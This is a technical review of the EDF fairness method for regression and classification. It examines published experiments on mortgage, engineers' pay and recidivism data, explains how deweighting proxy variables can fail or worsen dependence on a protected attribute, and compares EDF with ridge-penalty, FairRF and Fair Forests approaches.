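FOCI picked three variables that predicted race: the loan-to-value ratio, the applicant's mortgage credit score and whether the property was a condominium. Matloff and Zhang write that "after experiments" they kept only the loan-to-value ratio. R Documentation's *Mortgage Denial* defines this ratio as the loan divided by the property's assessed value, and bookdown's *Application to the Boston HMDA Data* gives its average as 0.74. A high ratio means a small down payment, so it measures the lender's risk but also reflects how much wealth an applicant's family could contribute.

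| Weight | Misclassification rate | ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.070 |
| 0.8 | 8.8% | 0.060 |
| 0.6 | 9.1% | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 9.2% | 0.043 |

ρ² falls at every step, by 38% in total, and all three deweighted forests have a slightly lower error than the original. The steady fall is encouraging. The gain in accuracy probably means nothing. By default, the qeML package that EDF relies on tests a model on a tenth of the data when there are fewer than 10,000 rows, which here means 238 applications. The difference between 9.4% and 9.2% is then less than half an application per split. One split of that size has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and an average over 100 splits about 0.2. Matloff and Zhang don't state how many they used for the mortgage data.

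### The nearest-neighbour result on mortgages

With the same data and the same C, 25 nearest neighbours gave very different results:

| Weight | Misclassification rate | ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.060 |
| 0.8 | 9.8% | 0.062 |
| 0.6 | 10.1% | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 10.1% | 0.056 |
| 0.2 | 11.9% | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.037 |
| 0.05 | 28.2% | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 32.5% | 0.024 |

When compared with a rule that uses no information, the results in the table don't fit Matloff and Zhang's conclusion that deweighting has "little impact on predictive accuracy" down to a weight of 0.2, or their description of the jumps below that weight as phase changes.

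The usual figure for the share of applications denied in this dataset is about 12%, so predicting approval for everyone gives an error of about 12%. At full weight, the nearest-neighbour model's error is about 2.5 percentage points lower. At a weight of 0.2, its error is 11.9%, so nearly all of that improvement is gone. ρ² halves at the same step, but a fairer model isn't much use if it predicts no better than approving everyone.

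The models in the last three rows do worse than predicting approval for every applicant, and the accuracy lost by making a model fairer can't explain this. If lenders denied 12% of applications, missed denials can account for at most 12 points of a model's error. A model with a 32.5% error must get at least 20 points from predicting denials for applicants who got their mortgage, and those would be nearly a quarter of all successful applicants.

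A model with 25 neighbours predicts a denial only when at least 13 of them were denied. As the weight on the loan-to-value ratio approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary nearest neighbours without that variable. Even if all the other variables were noise, the neighbours would be a random sample with about three denials in 25, and the chance of getting 13 or more would be about one in a million. The model would then predict approval for almost everybody and have an error near 12%. Losing information therefore moves this method towards approving everybody, and shouldn't raise its error far above 12%.

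So the 32.5% error rate almost certainly reflects the software or the set-up. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share of denials, because approving everyone would be wrong that often only if lenders had denied about a third of applications.

The cause isn't clear. The double multiplication in the later code, in *R/Quick.R* and *R/KNN.R*, doesn't fit the error in the table well. It creates the largest mismatch at a weight of 0.5 and almost none at 0.01, where both versions of the loan-to-value ratio are close to zero, but the error follows the opposite pattern. Some other difference in how the 2022 code treated training and test applications might be responsible.

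Only the first four rows of the table are usable, and there ρ² barely changes as the weight falls from 1 to 0.4. The low values of ρ² at the bottom of the table are not evidence of fairness, because predictions that have lost their connection with creditworthiness will tend to lose their connection with race as well.

Matloff and Zhang also compared these predictions with those of a model that included race. They report the squared correlation between the two sets of predictions in two columns, labelled "black.0" and "black.1". It was 0.79 and 0.78 at full weight, and 0.74 and 0.78 at a weight of 0.2. They take this as a sign that the outcome isn't strongly related to race and that the loan-to-value ratio is an appropriate proxy. The figures can't support the second claim, because the similarity of two models' predictions depends on all the variables the models share, and it would be high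 even for a C that had nothing to do with race. The comparison also stops at a weight of 0.2, just before the error jumps.

### Two runs on the pay data that disagree

Mittal and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour version in dsld on the pay data. They used cross-validation, which divides the data into equal parts, or folds, and uses each part in turn to test a model trained on the others.

In the five-fold run, lowering the weight on occupation cut the correlation between predicted income and sex from 0.10 to 0.06. (These are plain correlations, so they aren't comparable with the 0.22 and 0.15 from the linear test.) But the mean absolute error rose from about $25,860 to $29,441, mostly when the weight dropped from 0.5 to 0.3. In the ten-fold run, which used Python, the error hardly changed.

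A rise of almost $3,600 in the average miss is too large to come from losing the information in occupation. Judging by the linear model, removing occupation completely would raise the average miss by a few hundred dollars. Chance can't explain the rise either, because cross-validation tests the model on all 20,090 engineers, so the standard error of the average miss is only about $240.

One known difference between the runs is that the five-fold run treated both sex and age as sensitive, while the ten-fold run treated only sex as sensitive. The dsld code removes every sensitive variable from the predictors, so the five-fold model predicted income from only education, occupation and weeks worked. Many engineers have the same values for all three.

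These duplicates make the five-fold result stranger. Suppose a new engineer has at least 25 exact matches in the training data. Those matches are at distance zero whatever the weight on occupation, so they remain the nearest neighbours until that weight reaches zero. Lowering it from 1 to 0.3 should therefore have had little effect on the error or the correlation.

The double multiplication would explain why both changed, because exact matches are then no longer at distance zero. At a weight of 0.3, the search matches engineers in occupations 100, 101, 106 and 140, about half of the data, with those in occupation 141. Below about 0.24, it also matches engineers in occupation 102 with those in 141, so everybody is compared with the engineers in 141.

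For people in occupations 100 and 101, this mismatch raises the predicted income by roughly $18,000, easily enough to add a few thousand dollars to the average error. People in occupation 102 earn almost as much as those in 141, so mismatching them as well adds little error. The bug would therefore cause a large jump in error between 0.5 and 0.3 and little change afterwards, which is the pattern in the five-fold run. It would also lower the correlation with sex, because a person's real occupation would no longer affect the prediction.

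This is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof, because Mittal and colleagues may have used a different version of the code. The ten-fold run is still unexplained. Adding age to the predictors wouldn't prevent the mismatch, since about one engineer in seven works in occupation 141 and the new engineer will usually be close in age to some of them. Correct code would produce a flat error in a dataset this large, unless the weights were tiny. The two runs may have used different versions of the code or different settings.

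Until someone repeats the nearest-neighbour tests with corrected code, neither dataset gives a reliable estimate of how much deweighting worsens this method's predictions. Anyone using the method should at least check that a very small weight gives nearly the same predictions as deleting the variable.

### How much weight the results can bear

The linear and forest results are more believable, partly because they agree with each other and with what the methods should do. But they come from a short list of settings that Matloff and Zhang call "only exploratory" and didn't try to optimize. Matloff and Zhang also dropped two of the three candidate proxies in the mortgage data because of experiments they didn't publish, and they mention successful examples "not included here". This is normal for a paper that introduces a method, but readers can't tell how often deweighting gave poor results.

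C was small in every test, with one variable each for pay and mortgages and four for reoffending. Modern lending and hiring models may have dozens of proxies or more, and Matloff and Zhang name large sets as a priority for future work. The package guide suggests adding weeks worked to C in the pay data but gives no result. Its forest example sets the weight on occupation to 1, which means no deweighting.

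Only the reoffending test comes close to a comparison with deleting C, because its smallest weight was 0.01. The nearest-neighbour test on mortgages also used a weight that low, but its results at such low weights aren't credible. For the linear model and the mortgage forest, the results show that some deweighting hurts predictions little, but not whether deleting C would have hurt them much more. Adding a model without C as an extra row in the results would have taken a few lines of code.

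Noise is the easiest problem to fix. In the pay data, the error from a single split has a standard deviation of about $1,100. The package guide's first two runs, with penalties of 0.2 and 1, gave errors of $26,653 and $25,550, and almost all of that difference comes from which 1,000 people were in the test set.

Averaging over many splits reduces the noise, but using the same splits for every setting would reduce it much more. Nearly identical models make nearly identical mistakes on the same people, so most of the noise cancels when the analyst subtracts one model's error from the other's. Suppose two models' predictions differ by $3,000 for a typical engineer. The difference between their mean errors then has a standard deviation of at most about $95 per split if the models share splits, compared with about $1,500 if they don't. Matloff and Zhang apparently used separate splits, because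 with shared ones, penalties of 1, 4 and 25 would have given almost exactly the same error.

An analyst who picks the weight with the lowest error from such a table also needs fresh data to estimate how well that weight performs, because the lowest of eight noisy errors is likely to be low partly by luck.

There seems to be no published test of EDF by an independent group. A test that didn't use the method's name would be easy to miss, but EDF appears to have few users. By August 2024, the original package's GitHub page had five stars and two copies made by other users, and it had last been updated in August 2023. The dsld tests aren't independent, because seven undergraduates at Davis developed that package under Matloff's direction. Matloff announced EDF in R-bloggers' *A New Approach to Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), where he called the paper the first of two on fair machine learning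 and said he expected the second within weeks.

The experiments would be easy to replicate because the three datasets come with free R packages and the linear test needs only ordinary regression software. A useful first attempt would rerun the pay and reoffending tests on shared splits, leave out the custody date, and include the full and reduced models as the two endpoints in every table.

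## When does limiting a variable fail, or make dependence worse?

Deweighting moves a model towards the reduced model, which leaves out the variables in C. If the reduced model's predictions still depend heavily on S, deweighting further won't normally help. Sometimes the reduced model depends on S more than the full model does, and then deweighting can increase the dependence from the start.

### The reduced model usually sets the floor

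In a linear regression with one proxy, EDF's predictions are a weighted average of the full and reduced models' predictions, so the gap between two groups always lies between the two models' gaps. If both models' predictions correlate with S in the same direction, EDF's predictions correlate with S at least as strongly as the weaker of the two. This is because the covariance of EDF's predictions with S is the weighted average of the two models' covariances, while the standard deviation of EDF's predictions is never larger than the weighted average of the two models' standard deviations.

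An analyst who wants less dependence than the reduced model has must therefore put more variables in C, possibly many more, depending on how much information the others carry about the protected attribute. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) used Adult, a standard dataset of about 45,000 Americans for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They removed gender, age, marital status and race, and then every variable whose correlation with any of these was above 0.35. Only six variables were left: years of education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours.

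They then trained three classifiers to predict gender from these six variables. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80, compared with about 0.94 for the larger set of variables and 0.5 for guessing. The accuracy was about 75%, only about 7 percentage points above the 68% that a classifier would score by always guessing "male". Removing the obvious proxies greatly reduced the information about gender but left a good deal of it.

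A model that predicts income from these variables needn't use that information, so Cornacchia and colleagues also checked the income predictions. They compared the share of high-earning men that a model correctly identified with the share of high-earning women. Removing the proxies narrowed the difference in four of seven ordinary models and widened it in the other three. The test data contained only about 170 high-earning women, so most of these changes could be due to chance. All seven models became 1 to 7 percentage points less accurate, with no clear gain in fairness on this measure.

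### When one variable offsets another

Suppose a lender predicts each applicant's risk of default from their debt and income, and doesn't want the predictions to depend on age. Older applicants tend to owe more and earn more. Debt raises the predicted risk and income lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel, and older applicants look only slightly riskier than younger ones.

A lender that deweights income because it is a proxy for age can widen the gap in predicted risk between older and younger applicants. The model still raises older applicants' predicted risk because of their larger debts, but it now lowers that risk less for the income that pays those debts.

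To put numbers on this, let x be debt, c income and S age. Each has variance 1, and each pair has correlation 0.5. The outcome is a risk score, Y = x − 0.5c + noise, where the noise is unrelated to the other variables. As before, s is the share of the full model in the mixture:

| s | Coefficient on income | Coefficient on debt | Covariance with age | Added squared error | Squared correlation with age |
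|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.975 | 0.263 | 0.002 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.875 | 0.313 | 0.047 | 0.160 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.250 |

Removing income triples the squared correlation with age and makes the predictions less accurate. If debt kept its coefficient of 1, the result would be even worse, because the covariance would rise to 0.5.

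Whether removing a proxy helps depends on a simple product. Let r be the part of c that the other variables can't predict, and let β be c's coefficient in the full model. Removing c changes the covariance between the predictions and S by

−β × Cov(r, S)

In this example r is c − 0.5x, which has a covariance of 0.25 with age. Since β is −0.5, removing c raises the prediction's covariance with age by 0.125. The correlations among c, x and S were the same in the earlier worked example, where Y was c + x + noise, but the proxy c had a positive effect on Y (β was 1), so removing it lowered the covariance by 0.25.

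Offsetting effects can also make partial deweighting better than either extreme. Suppose income matters three times as much, so that Y = x − 1.5c + noise. The full model then gives older applicants slightly lower predicted risks, with a squared correlation of 0.036. The reduced model gives them higher ones, with a squared correlation of 0.25. At s = 1/3 the correlation is exactly zero. An analyst who assumes more deweighting is always fairer would pass this point and end up with about seven times the full model's squared correlation.

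Large offsets occur in real models. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) fitted a linear regression to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic variables. S was the percentage of residents who were Black minus the percentage who were white. They examined components of the model, each formed by multiplying every term by its own number between 0 and 1. One component had a squared correlation of 0.40 with S and 14.5 times the variance of the model's predictions. The rest of the model cancelled most of that variance.

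Deweighting with EDF wouldn't simply expose such a component, because refitting the model also changes the other coefficients. But with so much cancellation, an analyst can't judge a variable's effect on the group gap from that variable alone.

### How should an analyst choose C?

Matloff and Zhang suggest relying on expert knowledge or one of the many methods for selecting variables. Expert judgement is the only option for a firm with no data on S. It works well for an obvious proxy such as occupation, but few experts could spot a combination of dozens of variables that acts as a proxy, or guess which variables offset each other.

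The simplest way to screen variables is to compute each one's correlation with S. Mittal and colleagues used a function in the dsld package to do this when they picked occupation in the pay data. As the lending example shows, an analyst can't tell from this correlation whether deweighting a variable will help. The screen can also miss variables that matter. Yeom and colleagues give a case where one variable is uncorrelated with S, but adding it to another reproduces S exactly. For example, X₁ could be S plus random noise, and X₂ the same noise with its sign reversed. X₂ alone carries no information about S, so a correlation screen would rank it last, but a model can use it to remove the noise from X₁. If S and the noise have equal variance and the model predicts X₁ + X₂, removing X₂ cuts the prediction's squared correlation with S from 1 to 0.5.

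The crime data contain a realistic version of the same problem. The variable most strongly associated with race had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it. A component built from 58 of the 90 variables had a squared correlation with race of at least 0.85, and its variance was about a third of the variance of the model's predictions. Yeom and colleagues found that setting aside any one variable made little difference, because related variables still formed proxies nearly as strong. Deweighting one or two of these variables would probably also achieve little.

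This isn't true of every dataset. The same researchers approximated a model that Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. It had only eight inputs, and no component with noticeable influence had a squared correlation with race above about 0.06. Much of the association with race came from gang membership, and no component reached 0.033 without it. A small C could be enough in a model like this.

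FOCI, the algorithm that Matloff and Zhang used for the reoffending and mortgage data, does take combinations into account. Azadkia and Chatterjee designed it to start with the variable that best predicts S, then repeatedly add the one that contributes the most new information given those already chosen, and stop when no variable seems to add any. The last variables chosen can be unreliable, though. For the reoffending data, FOCI picked an indicator for being female second and an indicator for being male seventh, although the male indicator adds nothing once the female one is known.

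A bigger limitation is that FOCI chooses variables only by their relationship to S, so it would select income in the lending example. Another dsld function uses random forests to find variables that are important for predicting both Y and S. This avoids deweighting variables that the model barely uses, but importance scores have no sign, so the function can't distinguish a variable that widens the gap from one that narrows it.

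Yeom and colleagues offer a more direct way to search an existing linear model for proxies. The analyst sets a minimum squared correlation with S, and an optimiser looks for the component with the largest variance that meets this minimum. An approximate version took less than a second on their datasets. This version can raise false alarms because it can overstate the component's variance, as it did by a factor of three or four in the Chicago data, but it never misses a proxy that exceeds the chosen thresholds.

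| Way of choosing C | Considers combinations? | Considers Y? | Detects offsetting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each variable with S | No | No | No |
| FOCI | Yes | No | No |
| Forest importance for Y and S | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search for strong components | Yes | Yes, through the coefficients | Partly |
| Gap with and without the candidate set | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The check in the last row is the easiest to carry out. The analyst fits the model with and without the whole candidate set and compares the gap between groups in the two models. The analyst should remove the whole set at once, because two variables that carry the same information can each look harmless when the other stays in the model.

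### Who bears the loss?

Even when deweighting reduces dependence on S, some people get worse predictions, and they may belong to the group the analyst wants to protect. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) gives the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged applicants with excellent essays lose a way to show their ability.

Their theory covers an institution that ranks applicants and admits a fixed share of them. Applicants belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group, but two applicants with the same characteristics are equally qualified whatever their group. The groups differ in that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises at every step up the scale of qualification. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells using only some of the variables, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. The theory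 also assumes that different cells never have the same average by coincidence.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two results about such rules:

- For every simple rule, a more complex one exists that is at least as good at every admission rate, both in the average quality of those admitted and in the share from the disadvantaged group. At some admission rate it is strictly better on both.
- If a rule ignores group membership and averages together people with different qualifications, adding group membership makes it more accurate but admits fewer disadvantaged applicants.

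It is tempting to read the first result as saying that removing a proxy hurts the disadvantaged group. It doesn't say that, because the better rule may have to use group membership. One of their own examples makes this clear. Suppose 500 advantaged and 500 disadvantaged people apply for 370 places, and an applicant is qualified only if they have two skills. In the advantaged group, 90% have skill 1 and 80% have skill 2. In the disadvantaged group, the figures are 10% and 20%, and the skills are independent within each group. (These numbers are for illustration.)

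A rule that uses both skills admits the 370 qualified people, of whom only 10 are disadvantaged. A rule that uses only skill 1 has to choose 370 at random from the 500 people who have it. It admits about 37 disadvantaged applicants, but the 10 who are qualified now have a 74% chance of a place instead of a guaranteed one. A third rule could admit those 10 first and then draw the other 360 at random from the remaining people with skill 1. It would admit about 39 disadvantaged applicants, and slightly more qualified people overall than the rule that uses only skill 1. But it has to favour a qualified disadvantaged applicant over an equally qualified advantaged one, which EDF can't do because it never uses S.

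The assumption about disadvantage also matters. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that it must require more than a lower average. They construct a case where the disadvantaged group is less qualified on average but looks more qualified among people with the same value of the one variable the rule uses. Adding group membership to the rule then helps that group.

The theory doesn't directly cover partial deweighting, because a deweighted regression gives different scores to people with different characteristics instead of averaging them in cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave linear approximations as an open question. But the incentive to use S also arises in linear regression with one proxy. If the full model is correct and S has no effect of its own, the full model's errors are unrelated to S. Deweighting adds (1 − s)βr to the errors, and the covariance of this term with S is (1 − s)β ×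 Cov(r, S). Unless β or Cov(r, S) is zero, knowing S improves the prediction once s falls below 1, and improves it more as s falls further.

A firm that never uses S can ignore this, but a manager who meets the applicants may not be able to. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers used race to guess what they could no longer ask.

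Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that removing a variable can hurt some groups even if it adds no information to the other variables. Their theory concerns linear models with more variables than training records, fitted to data without noise by choosing the smallest coefficients that fit perfectly.

Suppose the truth is Y = 2u + 2v, and a third variable q equals u + αv, where α is a fixed number. The only training record has u = 1, v = 0, q = 1 and Y = 2, so the effect of v can't be learned from it. Without q, the smallest coefficients that fit are 2 on u and 0 on v. With q, they are 1 on u and 1 on q, which gives v an effective coefficient of α. If α is 2, keeping q gives the right answer. If α is −2, keeping q doubles the error compared with removing it. Whether removing q helps or hurts people who differ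 mainly in v therefore depends on α, which can't be determined from the training data.

Their experiments had a similar pattern. In one, a neural network learned from 1,000 labelled photos of celebrities to predict whether each was wearing lipstick, with or without being told whether the person wore earrings. These are the average accuracies over 50 runs:

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with earrings variable | Accuracy without it |
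|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy rose by up to 26 points for people who didn't fit the usual pattern and fell by 11 points for people who wore both.

The same mechanism applies gradually under partial deweighting. In the example with q, tripling the penalty on q's squared coefficient halves that coefficient to 0.5, so the implied coefficient on v becomes α/2. If α is 4, the implied coefficient is off by 2 whether q is kept or removed, but correct under this partial penalty. The mechanism hardly matters for the pay data, which have 19,090 training records and only about ten columns, so least squares has a single solution. In another experiment, Khani and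 Liang also found that the differences shrank as they added training data. Their result is more relevant to models with thousands of variables, such as those that use text or browsing histories.

### Enlarging C, testing the dial and taking small steps

A larger C lowers the floor if it includes the variables that carry the remaining information about S, but it also risks a greater loss of accuracy. Matloff and Zhang suggest enlarging C for all three of their datasets, but doing so doesn't reliably prevent offsetting. Suppose the lender puts both debt and income in C, each with a penalty of half the number of rows. The coefficients shrink from 1 and −0.5 to about 0.56 and −0.19. Income's coefficient shrinks proportionally more, so the squared correlation with age rises from 0.083 to 0.143, even though the covariance falls from 0.25 to 0.19. Penalising only debt would be better in this example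 because it shrinks both coefficients in the same proportion, which narrows the gap and keeps the squared correlation at 0.083.

The analyst can also test each setting on held-out data that include S, though a firm without any data on S can't do this. The dsld package automates the test by reporting the error and the correlation with S at every weight. In the ten-fold nearest-neighbour test by Mittal and colleagues, the correlation between predicted income and sex was lowest, at 0.028, with a weight of 0.1 on occupation, and rose to 0.040 as the weight fell to 0.01. This is weak evidence of real offsetting, because the suspected bug or chance could explain the rise, but it shows why an analyst shouldn't assume that the smallest weight is the fairest.

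Finally, small steps carry little risk. In the lending example, a step to s = 0.9 adds almost no error and raises the squared correlation only from 0.083 to 0.096. The lender can undo it by refitting the model, though that won't help anyone who was refused a loan in the meantime. But changes this small are hard to detect. In the pay data, ρ² varied by about 0.027 from one random split to the next, about twice the size of the change in the lending example.

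With one proxy in a linear model, it is better to start by removing the proxy entirely. The gap between groups changes linearly between the full model and the reduced one, so fitting those two models shows which direction any intermediate setting will move the gap. With several proxies, the change can be nonlinear, so the analyst also needs to test some intermediate settings.

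## How does it compare with other ways of making predictions fairer?

EDF limits the influence of proxies, and the analyst finds out afterwards how much the predictions still depend on S. Other methods limit that dependence directly. Most need data on S, and some need the value of S for every new person.

### Bounding the share of the prediction that S explains

*Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* (Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to limit how much chosen variables influence a linear regression's predictions. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) explains and simplifies the method.

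The method first splits every variable in X into a part that S explains and a remainder. With all variables centred, the analyst regresses each column of X on S:

X = SB + U

If S is sex, SB is the average for the person's own sex, and U is the person's distance from that average. For example, if women work 45 weeks a year on average, a woman who works 50 weeks has a remainder of 5. Least squares guarantees that U is uncorrelated with S in the training data. A second regression then predicts Y from S and U:

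prediction = Sα + Uβ

Because S and U are uncorrelated, the variance of the predictions is Var(Sα) + Var(Uβ), and S's share of it is

Var(Sα) / (Var(Sα) + Var(Uβ))

The user sets a maximum r for this share. An r of 1 imposes no limit, while an r of 0 forces α to zero, so the prediction uses only U. When S is a single variable, the share equals the squared correlation between the predictions and S, so the predictions can still depend on S even when the share is zero.

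Komiyama's version chooses α and β together, so a change in r also changes the coefficients on U. In an example by Scutari and colleagues, those coefficients first rose and then fell as r increased, which would be hard to explain to a user. Their own version puts a ridge penalty on α alone:

||Y − Sα − Uβ||² + λ||α||²

In this method, β stays the same whatever the bound. The software checks S's share in the unpenalised model and stops if it is already below r. Otherwise, it searches for the λ that brings the share down to r. Both this method and EDF apply a ridge penalty to only some coefficients, but EDF penalises the proxies and leaves S out, while this method penalises S after subtracting its influence from the proxies.

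New users can misread the bound. Suppose S accounts for 7% of the variance of the predictions. A bound of 10% then has no effect. A bound of 5% is less strict than it sounds, because it shrinks α, and with it the predicted gap between the groups, by only 16%. A bound of 0.5% shrinks the gap by 74%.

Scutari and colleagues compared the two versions on five datasets, with 50 runs of ten-fold cross-validation. The ridge version usually predicted better at nonzero bounds, though the difference was negligible on the crime and German credit data. The two versions are identical when the bound is zero.

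They also tested a method by Zafar and colleagues that predicts from X alone and caps the covariance between the predictions and each sensitive attribute. With the cap set to zero, this method gave everyone the same prediction. Scutari and colleagues explain that it drops every variable that has any covariance with S. But zero covariance doesn't require that, because two variables with the same covariance with S cancel out if their coefficients are opposite. The identical predictions may therefore come from the software or the set-up. The cause matters because Zafar's method needs S only in training, which makes it a closer rival to EDF than the other two. The R package *fairml* (Scutari, 2026), updated in March 2026, implements all three.

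### Two comparisons that seem to disagree

Matloff and Zhang ran the ridge method on the engineers' pay data, with sex as S and bounds from 0.35 down to 0.05. The mean absolute error was between $25,322 and $25,538, on average about $175 lower than EDF's. But ρ² stayed near 0.22 for bounds from 0.35 to 0.10 and fell only to 0.214 at 0.05, whereas EDF had reached 0.15. Matloff and Zhang said that the method's failure to bring ρ² below 0.20 at any setting needed further investigation.

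Mittal and colleagues had a very different experience with the logistic version of the same method. They predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data, with race as S and five-fold cross-validation:

| Bound | Misclassification rate | Correlation with being Black | Correlation with being white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.25% | 0.274 | −0.176 |
| 0.6 | 26.25% | 0.274 | −0.176 |
| 0.1 | 26.63% | 0.165 | −0.109 |
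| 0.05 | 26.95% | 0.083 | −0.057 |
| 0.005 | 27.21% | 0.016 | −0.012 |

The correlation for Black defendants almost disappeared, at a cost of about one percentage point in accuracy.

Part of the explanation is that most of the bounds in the pay test were probably too loose to have an effect. The first two rows of the COMPAS table are identical for the same reason. In the pay data, ρ² changed only when the bound fell from 0.10 to 0.05, which suggests that sex accounts for between 5% and 10% of the variance of the predictions. The strictest bound Matloff and Zhang tested was 0.05, while Mittal and colleagues tested bounds up to ten times as strict.

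The choice of measure probably matters even more. Mittal and colleagues used the plain correlation with S, which is close to what the method controls. Matloff and Zhang used ρ², which replaces S with W, the probability of being a woman given X. If a model predicts from X alone, its predictions have the same covariance with W as with S, but this is no longer true when the model also uses S.

Suppose men earn $12,000 more than women on average. Differences in the other variables account for $3,000 of this, and the remaining $9,000 is the gap between men and women with the same X. With no bound, the ridge method predicts the whole $12,000 gap. With a bound of zero, it predicts no average gap between the groups, which requires predicting $3,000 more for a woman than for a man with the same X to offset the $3,000 from the other variables.

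Most of this change is invisible to ρ², because a man and a woman with the same X also have the same W. If X explains 5% of the variation in sex, the covariance between the predictions and W is proportional to

0.95 × $3,000 + 0.05 × α

where α is the predicted gap between men and women. The result is $3,450 when α is $12,000 and $2,850 when α is zero. Removing the entire gap therefore cuts this covariance by only 17% and ρ² by about 30%. EDF's predictions come from X alone, so ρ² captures its full effect. The measure favours EDF in this comparison, and the flat ρ² is not evidence that the ridge method fails.

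The ridge method's lower error also has a simple explanation, since it uses sex to predict pay and EDF doesn't. Pay differs by $9,634 between similar men and women, so I roughly calculate that adding sex to the model should cut the average error by $100 to $200, which is about the advantage Matloff and Zhang found.

A better test would include bounds of 0.01 and below and report the gap between men and women in dollars. It would also use held-out data, because the predictions can depend more strongly on S there. When Mittal and colleagues set a bound of 0.05 with age as S, the correlation between age and the predictions was −0.06 in the training data and −0.13 in the test data.

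### When nobody has recorded S

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) extends the splitting approach to data without S. Lin and Booth assume that each person belongs to an unrecorded group and that some variables, such as age and marital status, are distributed differently in each group. A mixture model estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group, and these probabilities replace S when the analyst splits X into two parts. For numerical outcomes, the method limits the estimated groups' share of the variance. For yes-or-no outcomes, it penalises the association between the groups and the predictions. A variable-selection step handles datasets with more variables than people.

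The mixture model finds the groups that best fit the data, which may not be the groups the analyst cares about. The estimated groups predicted gender in the Adult income data with an AUC of 0.70, race in the COMPAS data with an AUC of 0.62, and gender in a heart rhythm dataset with an AUC of 0.57, which is not much better than guessing. Lin and Booth report that the gap between groups on Adult was 0.058 with their method and 0.089 with an ordinary model. However, their figure measures the distance between estimated groups, so the gap between actual men and women may not have narrowed as much.

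*Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called FairRF, where RF stands for "related features", not "random forest". As in EDF, the analyst lists variables that are probably related to S, and the method keeps them in the model but limits their influence. FairRF penalizes covariance between the predictions and each listed variable, and it learns during training how much of the penalty to put on each one.

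FairRF restricts the predictions, while EDF restricts the coefficients. In the earlier example, where Y was c + x + noise, removing the proxy c left a covariance of 0.75 with S. A linear version of FairRF at full strength would require zero covariance with c, and the best such prediction is x − 0.5c. Its covariance with S is only 0.25, because x can no longer stand in for c. But it adds 2.25 to the squared error instead of 0.75, and among people with the same x, those with a higher c get a lower prediction even though their outcomes are higher on average.

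Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks on several datasets and compared FairRF with keeping the related variables, removing them, and penalising covariance with S itself. The gap in this table is the difference between groups in the average predicted probability:

| Treatment | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the related variables | 85.6% | 0.089 | 68.1% | 0.171 |
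| Remove them | 80.1% | 0.071 | 59.5% | 0.185 |
| FairRF | 83.2% | 0.066 | 66.1% | 0.143 |
| Penalise covariance with S | 84.5% | 0.058 | 67.4% | 0.122 |

On both datasets, FairRF was more accurate than removal and had a smaller gap. This comparison, which the EDF experiments lack, supports the general idea of limiting proxies instead of deleting them. Using S directly was more accurate still and had an even smaller gap.

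A further test weakens the case for choosing proxies carefully. Zhao and colleagues replaced the related variables with random sets of the same size. On Adult, accuracy was 83.0% and the gap was 0.057, smaller than with the variables they had chosen. Random sets did worse on COMPAS. They may have reduced the gap on Adult because penalizing almost any useful variable brings the predictions closer together, which makes gaps smaller. Anyone testing EDF could include a random C to check whether the choice of variables matters.

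FairRF's theoretical guarantee is also weak unless a proxy is very strongly correlated with S. If a proxy's correlation with S is q, predictions that are uncorrelated with the proxy can still have a correlation with S as high as √(1 − q²). This limit is 0.44 when q = 0.9, and 0.99 for the strongest single proxy in the pay data, which has q = 0.139.

### Changing the splits, the loss or the data

*Fair Forests* (Raff, Sylvester and Mills, 2018) uses S to choose the splits in a decision tree. It scores each split by its gain for predicting Y minus its gain for predicting S. Suppose a split on occupation has a gain of 0.08 for income and 0.03 for sex, while a split on age has a gain of 0.06 for income and 0 for sex. An ordinary tree would split on occupation, but a fair tree splits on age, because age scores 0.06 and occupation scores only 0.05 after the subtraction.

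On Adult, their forest cut the difference between men's and women's average predictions from 0.30 to zero, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 75.3%, about what predicting a low income for everyone would achieve. On the German credit data, accuracy was exactly 70.0%, the same as the share of good loans in that dataset (700 of 1,000). The forests also scored zero on a measure of how far each person's prediction differs from those of similar people. These results suggest that the forests gave nearly everybody the same prediction, which is fair only in a trivial sense.

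Raff and colleagues present the lack of settings as an advantage, but it also means the analyst can't choose a milder adjustment. Multiplying the gain for S by a number between 0 and 1 would make that possible.

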